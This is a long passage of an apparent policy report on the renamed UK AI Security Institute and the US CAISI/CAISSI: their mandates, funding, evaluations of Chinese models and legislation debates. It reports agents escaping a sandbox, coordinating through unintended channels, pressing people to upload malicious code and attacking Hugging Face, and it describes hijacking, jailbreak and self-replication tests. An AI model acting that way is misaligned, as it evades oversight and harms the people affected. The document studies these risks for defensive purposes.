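Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had been relaxed about the British renaming, welcomed the American one as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He pointed to the work on vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. The draft that Axios described supports this interpretation, as does a presentation that NIST's acting director gave a week after the announcement. In *NIST Announcements*, Burkhardt (2025) said the centre would stay within NIST and keep collaborating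 with its other AI programmes. Carson also had a reason to stress continuity, since he went on to ask lawmakers for more resources and authority for the centre.

On 4 June, Carvao thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. By 3 July, Carvao (2025) described a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasises "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. In his view, the new name reflected a change of purpose and was more than an administrative change, because the way governments describe institutions reflects what they think those institutions are for.

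Carson is right about the tests, and Carvao about what the government wanted from them. The centre's own later account of its priorities favours Carvao. In a presentation of 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) gave it five focus areas:

- spreading AI through the US economy;
- shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI;
- tracking strategic competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
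- protecting American AI from adversaries.

None of these mentions biological or chemical weapons, which Lutnick had named, or protecting the public from American models. This suggests that by then the centre was presenting itself chiefly as a supporter of American AI, though a short slide is weak evidence of how the staff spend their time, and secure deployment could cover a great deal.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

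On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order applies going forward, so existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term until they are amended.

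By the next afternoon, NIST had changed the title of its main AI web page, first published in 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact day is unclear, but it was between the order and 8 November, when *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, used the new name and noted that the centre had the old one "until recently".

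The order does not list office names among the kinds of document it covers, but departments seem to have applied it to them anyway. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal State Department cable extended the change to official titles, while preserving legal language and historical records. At NIST, replacing one term with the other would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The name NIST adopted puts innovation before standards and keeps the abbreviation almost the same.

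The second renaming did not change the centre's duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as the June 2025 statement, in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the page refers to "NIST staff" where the 2025 statement named the Information Technology Laboratory, NIST's computing division. That edit was made before the second renaming, since it already appears in the 20 March 2026 copy of the page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*.

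The new term was largely a public relations measure. Trump said that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley worried that a public backlash against AI and data centres would hold the industry back. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". In Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that the change is about more than the name, because Trump has stepped into a debate about whether AI leads to utopia or disaster. That may be true of the administration's politics, but the centre's mandate has not changed to reflect it.

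The new name is misleading in that it uses "superintelligence" far more broadly than researchers do. They use the word for a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which would include a program that recommends films. The name therefore does not mean that the centre has a special responsibility for superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and its staff will need another word for such systems.

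The legal definition could still change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Only Congress can put it into law, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House, has said that Congress will keep "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. Wiley's lawyers also warn that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and international industry standards. That would be a nuisance for a centre whose job includes shaping those standards.

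### The British and American changes compared

The table compares the British documents of February 2025 with the American statement of June 2025, and includes the AI Action Plan where it adds information.

| Subject | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Named | Named, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Named, with a new team | Absent |
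| Loss of control | Explicit in Kyle's speech | Absent from the statement; research on control in the plan |
| Bias and free speech | Outside the institute's focus | Absent from the statement; tests of Chinese models for censorship in the plan |
| Whose models to test | Any country's | American and adversary systems |
| Competition with rival countries | Absent | Named |
| Foreign regulation | Absent | The centre is to oppose it where "burdensome and unnecessary" |

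Both governments kept testing AI models for weapons and cyberattack risks, and both moved away from work on harms such as bias. But British ministers said that political speech was not their scientists' job, whereas the White House asked the American centre to examine it in Chinese models.

Kyle's department put a separate unit in charge of its partnership with Anthropic, whereas Lutnick and the White House gave commercial work to the centre itself. The centre's duty to resist foreign rules matches the administration's wider diplomacy. Six days before the order on "super intelligence", Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley.

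If Britain goes ahead with its planned AI legislation and Washington considers the law burdensome, the American centre will be responsible for opposing it while testing models alongside the British institute, its closest partner.

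## Did the British institute's work change after the new name?

When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he promised that its work would not change. By December 2026 it had changed a good deal, though not as most commentators had expected. The institute still tested how useful models were for cyberattacks and weapons, and studied some of AI's effects on society, though not bias. Its work on loss of control grew, although many readers of the 2025 press release thought the institute had given up on it. In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about this work.

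### Where the effort goes

Most of the research agenda that the institute published in May 2025 was already in the 2023 mandate, but crime beyond hacking was new, and bias no longer had an area of its own. The agenda covers three kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of chemistry and biology, and crime. It also covers autonomous systems, control, and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers and users intend). Two more areas, societal resilience and human influence, concern AI's effects on people and institutions.

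The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results from two years of tests on more than 30 models. Newer models have since beaten the scores it reports, but it is still a good guide to what the staff chose to measure.

The clearest trend was in cyber security. Models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. The staff also rated tasks by how long a human expert would need, and found that the length of task a model could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. In biology and chemistry, models had become better than experts with doctorates at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

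The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but some safeguards had become much harder to break. Between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

To study loss of control, the staff tested models on the skills they would need to copy themselves onto other computers without permission. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tasks were simplified, and they measured ability, not whether a model would try to copy itself.

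The institute also kept studying the psychological effects of AI, which ministers had left out of all four documents on the renaming. In its survey of about 2,000 people in Britain, a third had used AI in the past year for emotional support or social contact, and 4% did so every day.

Ministers had not mentioned persuasion either, but the institute's researchers helped run one of the largest experiments on it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Some of this work probably began before the renaming,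 so it is better evidence that the institute continued existing research than that it would start similar research today.

The grants show a stronger shift towards alignment. Before the renaming, the institute had opened a programme on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on the sectors and institutions that use it, with £4 million for the first round. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, and the institute had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. This comparison is a crude measure of priorities, because it leaves out the institute's own staff and computing, and because outside partners supplied part of the money. Those partners include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. Still, the fund suggests that the institute had not decided to study only human adversaries.

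The institute has also grown from two dozen researchers in early 2024. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said it had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts" by October 2026, but he gave no breakdown by subject. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the staff with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They add that several other national institutes use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations.

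Ministers also changed how they described the institute. In February 2025 Kyle listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a written statement to Parliament in September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) said that the institute existed to understand the most advanced systems and their risks, give the government independent evidence, and help developers strengthen "security and alignment" before release. He did not mention crime, the only subject the renaming had added.

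### The institute's own incident

Narayan made that statement because of a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and the institute had reported one of its own.

According to Narayan, the operators in each incident gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little supervision. One agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel that nobody had meant to give them. Some agents tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

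All of this happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some of the tasks were impossible as instructed. Some models had been told they were in a simulation, and kept acting as if they were after reaching the real internet. In the institute's case, staff had intentionally given the agent internet access.

After detecting the incident, the institute stopped all related activity, investigated, and published the results. It is now limiting internet access more tightly, monitoring evaluations as they run, and strengthening the sandboxes, the sealed environments where it tests agents. Narayan said that existing good practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented all the incidents. This is reassuring about the technology, but it also suggests that the institute fell short of good security practice, despite having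 "security" in its name and drawing on advice from the National Cyber Security Centre.

The incident also shows a drawback of testing for loss of control. To learn what an agent would do with access to real systems, a tester has to provide either that access or a convincing imitation. A tighter sandbox makes the test safer but may reveal less about how the agent behaves outside it.

### The measures of October 2026

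Narayan gave his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. The same day, the government published a list of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Some were ordinary cyber defence. Ministers wanted to extend two pilots that had used frontier models to help find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

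Other measures dealt with AI systems that act on their own. The government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to the rules around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from new AI risks. It named loss of control as one of these risks, describing it as autonomous systems evading human oversight. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and promised later support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

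Transformer argued in 2025 that calling the work "security" might protect it politically. The October measures support that argument, since ministers could use a cyber security bill to address loss of control. But the bill mainly covers organisations that run essential services and their suppliers. It could make a hospital better prepared for a rogue agent without placing any duty on the company that trained the agent. Most of the measures were also plans to examine something, with the details left for later.

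Narayan announced in the speech that the institute would take a significant role in technical standards. That afternoon it was to publish an initial view of the areas where it most wanted progress on standards. Seven weeks later, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Common standards would make it easier to compare test results, which had been difficult in the first joint test in 2024.

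Later in the month, ahead of the Budget on 28 October, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an AI package that included an additional £120 million for the institute, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than the Frontier AI Taskforce's starting budget. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, lists a further £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund.

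Biosecurity therefore received more than the institute did. The government had already promised £115 million in its defence investment plan for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with agents. These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. But they show that Britain now pays for much of its work against misuse outside the institute, and that judging the government's priorities from the institute's research alone would underestimate its spending on biological threats.

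### The directors' letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July. The next day Burnham read from the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons select committees. The institute published it that afternoon at his request, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

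The directors' first concern was that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that in the institute's own tests, the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks had fallen from eight months to under five by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Over a year, doubling every eight months makes the tasks nearly three times as long, while doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long.

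The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, which could cause significant harm.

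They ended by saying that progress could now be extremely quick, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of a company approaching recursive self-improvement, might appear only once the process was under way. Self (2026) quotes this point at length in *Burnham*.

The directors did not predict that anyone would lose control of AI. A lack of evidence that a technique will work on future models is not evidence that it will fail. The cyber figures alone do not fully support the letter's conclusion, because they measure how long models can work on one kind of task, not how much faster a company's research is going or whether its staff can still supervise it. The point about timing is harder to dismiss, because if the evidence comes late, a government that waits for it will also act late.

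Some coverage made the letter sound more definite than it was. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed to the institute a statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that Burnham said this himself, between two quotations from the letter, in answer to a question from Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript. The directors themselves described recursive self-improvement as highly uncertain.

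Burnham also discussed misuse that day, telling the committee that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have relied on AI tools. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect organisations looking harder for signs of AI, but the institute clearly had plenty of work to do on adversaries.

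Yet the institute's directors used their letter to warn that a company could automate its research to get better models and end up with systems its staff cannot oversee. This could happen without an adversary, and nobody would intend it, so the intent test classes it as a safety problem. Burnham's office also used the older word when it promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

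The new name was a poor guide to the institute's work. Loss of control stayed in the remit, as Kyle had said it would, but not because of the name. The staff kept working on the subject, and the incidents of 2026 then made it hard for any minister to ignore. Without such incidents, a government that wanted a narrower institute could still use the name to justify the change.

### Consent instead of legal powers

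A company that uses AI to build its next model does that work internally, long before release. The institute still has no legal powers, so it can examine the work only if the company agrees.

In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that, after work with the developers and the US government, it was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

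The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, made the fullest case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". It said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The company makes the decision in such a disagreement, however good the institute's evidence is.

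The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. The country lacks legal powers to obtain models, mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The MPs also found insufficient controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release. This last gap bears most directly on the directors' letter, because recursive self-improvement would begin with internal use. If a law gave the institute access to a model only shortly before launch, that access would come too late to help.

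Before the renaming, the government had seemed ready to go further. Radmore noted in *Government responds on governance of AI* that ministers had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. Parliament could do that by establishing the institute in law, which would make it harder to abolish, without giving it the power to demand anything from companies.

Ministers then became more cautious. In March 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered a question about regulatory powers for the institute by restating the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). That July, when an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers, Clark replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan repeated this in April 2026, when asked about requiring independent safety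 assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said the institute's role was to build an evidence base on the risks and inform the government's decisions.

Regulation at the point of use works well for many products; a medical regulator, for example, knows more than an AI institute about what makes a diagnostic tool safe for patients. But it does not cover the incidents of summer 2026, which happened during testing and development, before there was any use to regulate. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised this with Narayan in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

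Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and according to the Cabinet Office's press release, his message to companies was that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control the risks. He opened the speech with the factory inspectors whom Britain first appointed in 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them. The institute has the opposite problem, because it has more than a hundred experts but no law for them to enforce.

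Ministers have reasons to hesitate. The committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that has made the institute's work possible, and companies may tell a research partner things they would not tell a regulator. The committee also acknowledged that American and Chinese firms, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company might then delay its British launch, and the rule would do little about an open-weight model that anyone can download. A statute would not have settled the September dispute either, because the obstacle was the US government. It could have left American companies facing conflicting demands from the British and US governments.

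These objections apply less to incident reporting, which does not require a company to hand over a model. The government already plans to make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

Those who want more power for the institute disagree about how much. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning it into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The committee would leave decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. Under ControlAI's plan the institute would both gather the evidence and rule on it, which would make its findings more consequential but might also make companies more guarded with its researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of independent evaluators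 and concentrate on neglected research such as verification. They also advise it not to become a research funder, though it already funds research through the Alignment Project.

If the institute were given more powers, it would also need closer scrutiny. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. The institute had then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when MPs would be away.

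In response to the directors' letter, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. His response included no new powers over developers. He asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they remain free to decline.

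## What has the American centre done with its new mission?

Since June 2025 the American centre has published detailed evaluations of Chinese AI models, as Lutnick and the AI Action Plan required. It has also tested American models, often before release, but has said much less about them in public. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its evaluations and had no permanent director, and its officials had begun reporting informally to the White House.

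### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled the industry that January. It was the first time a government agency had comprehensively compared DeepSeek's models with the leading American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

The staff tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that the centre had built with universities and federal agencies.

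The best American model beat V3.1, the most capable of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The table gives seven of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved. CAISI republished them that December, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber security | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
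| Cybench | Cyber security | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Science and knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | Science and knowledge | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

Lutnick said the evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates". The best American model had a large lead in cyber security and software engineering, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek was close to parity in science and mathematics (FDD, 2025). On the seven benchmarks in those subjects, DeepSeek's V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on five. Gpt-oss was the only American model in the evaluation that people could download and run themselves, as they could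 with DeepSeek's models.

The staff found that GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 and cost 35% less on average, despite DeepSeek's low prices.

### Hijacking, jailbreaks and political narratives

To measure agent hijacking, the staff gave an agent simulated tools and a legitimate task, and hid a malicious instruction in the data. If the agent carried out that instruction, they counted it as hijacked. CAISI had used this method before, combining scenarios from AgentDojo, a public testing framework, with others that its staff wrote.

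Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were still on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details in the simulation. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the underlying rates: R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. In another set of tests, V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model wrote none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

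Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model complies with something it would normally refuse. When the staff applied a common jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American models responded to 8%.

There was no standard test for political narratives, so the staff wrote their own. They asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each model's answers agreed with. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models. Ticong reports shares of 5% for V3.1 in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. Since the staff ran DeepSeek's models on their own computers, the slant came from the models and not from a filter on the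 company's service.

The centre also did the market research that Lutnick had asked for. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. In the four weeks after its release, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model received in its first month.

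### The limits of the comparison

MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the centre called its results preliminary and said some of its measures had "methodological limitations". The centre also said that including a model in the evaluation was not a claim that it was better than any other. Lutnick's statement, however, did claim that some models were better than others, and he added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican member of the House, told Axios he hoped the evaluation would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

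The results also dated quickly, because DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2, in the same week (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*). The American models came from only two companies. MeriTalk observed that they did not include xAI's Grok, which has generated misinformation and hateful language.

Hartford, who develops models without the usual refusals, called the evaluation a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that the centre used private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce, tested for Chinese bias but not American bias, and found no backdoors, though NIST had not claimed to find any. He also complained that it had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. The evaluation did include gpt-oss, although a single open model is a weak basis for comparison. Hartford accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier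 to jailbreak, and put this down to less spending on safety training.

His strongest point is about bias. Questions about Chinese politics can show whether a model repeats Beijing's line, but would reveal little about whether it favours Washington's. He also distinguished between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running a downloaded model, which sends nothing. The staff tested downloaded models, so their results are not evidence about the app's privacy.

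The jailbreaking result probably matters less than the gap between 94% and 8% suggests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it so that it no longer refuses requests, so a capable criminal has little need for a jailbreak. Hijacking is a more practical concern, because the victim is an ordinary user or business whose agent reads an email containing malicious instructions.

### GLM-5.2 and the centre's impartiality

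The centre's evaluations in 2026 were harder to reduce to a simple political message. On 1 May CAISI reported that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. The staff had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

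To estimate the eight-month gap, they borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of success. The staff look for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescale them so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. The single score doesn't show differences between subjects. In mathematics, for example, the two models were almost level.

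CAISI next evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

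GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. The staff set up four malicious tasks and hid the instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination, they used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best in a separate trial, and none of these attacks hijacked the model. They then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

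Its safeguards were less consistent. The staff sent it 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even when the staff used a jailbreak. But it never refused when they had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). This suggests that its safeguards respond to malicious wording more than to the nature of the work. In biology, it answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, but many more than the American models.

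The American models had an advantage in the safeguard tests because the staff tested them as the public would use them, with any separate filters the developer had added. They tested GLM-5.2 without such filters, because someone who downloads the model would not have them. This is a realistic comparison of what users get, but it doesn't show which company trained its model better. The centre also warned that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the results for such a model show only how hard it is to misuse through prompts.

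These evaluations are good evidence that the staff measure fairly. They published the finding that a Chinese model resisted every public hijacking attack, which a centre that wanted only bad news about China would have left out. In the mathematics tests they used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower. They also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that they had set the model up properly. But they did not accept all its claims. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on one of the centre's private tests it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

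The more favourable results for GLM-5.2 do not necessarily mean that the centre had become fairer, since the model may have been better protected than DeepSeek's. The hijacking tests had also changed, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Even if the tests were fair, the choice of models might not be impartial. The evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 all examined Chinese models, with American ones as the yardstick, as the White House had asked in the AI Action Plan. A reader who saw only these evaluations would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese AI than about those of American AI.

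### Testing American models before release

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

The agreements allow the centre to evaluate models before and after their public release, and to do other research with the companies. Testing after release is useful because attackers keep finding new techniques and developers keep changing their products. NIST said the centre had already completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. It did not name the models or give any results.

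Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a model's refusal to write an exploit doesn't show whether it could have written one. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre's staff measured what GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could do by using versions that lacked the developers' external filters but kept the refusals trained into the models. They then tested the public versions to see how well the safeguards worked. The staff ran both sets of tests through the companies' cloud services, so the centre did not need copies of the models.

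The agreements also cover testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's list of duties mentioned only unclassified evaluations. In a classified setting, a weapons scientist can ask questions that would themselves reveal secrets, and judge the answers against knowledge that is not public. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group formed in November 2024. But the centre cannot publish classified results, and will find them harder to share with foreign partners.

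Industry welcomed the agreements. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called the centre "the right institutional home" for this work. The arrangement suits companies because it is voluntary and gives them a single point of contact in the government. The centre still cannot delay a release, but the White House has informal influence, as its September 2026 request to withhold models from the British institute showed.

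### DualChem, a private test

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published the first results from DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. They had worked together since February 2025 under a joint research agreement. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

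DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a well-trained model can recognise and refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous, because the same procedure might produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

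Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a dangerous use. The researchers had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, and to answer more readily when the reverse was true, but found no such pattern.

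Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. A set of questions can show what information a model has and will provide, but only an uplift study with people can show whether a novice could use the answers.

Scale keeps the questions private. If developers or their models see a test in advance, a high score may show only that the model has learned the test. Other parts of NIST are taking a similar approach. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme from July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data.

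The centre's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show why private tests are useful and why they are hard to interpret. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, the centre's private test, V4 Pro scored only 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 Pro's larger drop could mean that DeepSeek trained it to do well on the public test, but the American GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same scores, 73% and 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder for less capable models.

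Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks applies here too, because outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good. Scale also has a commercial interest in the approach. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" for any field the government cares about.

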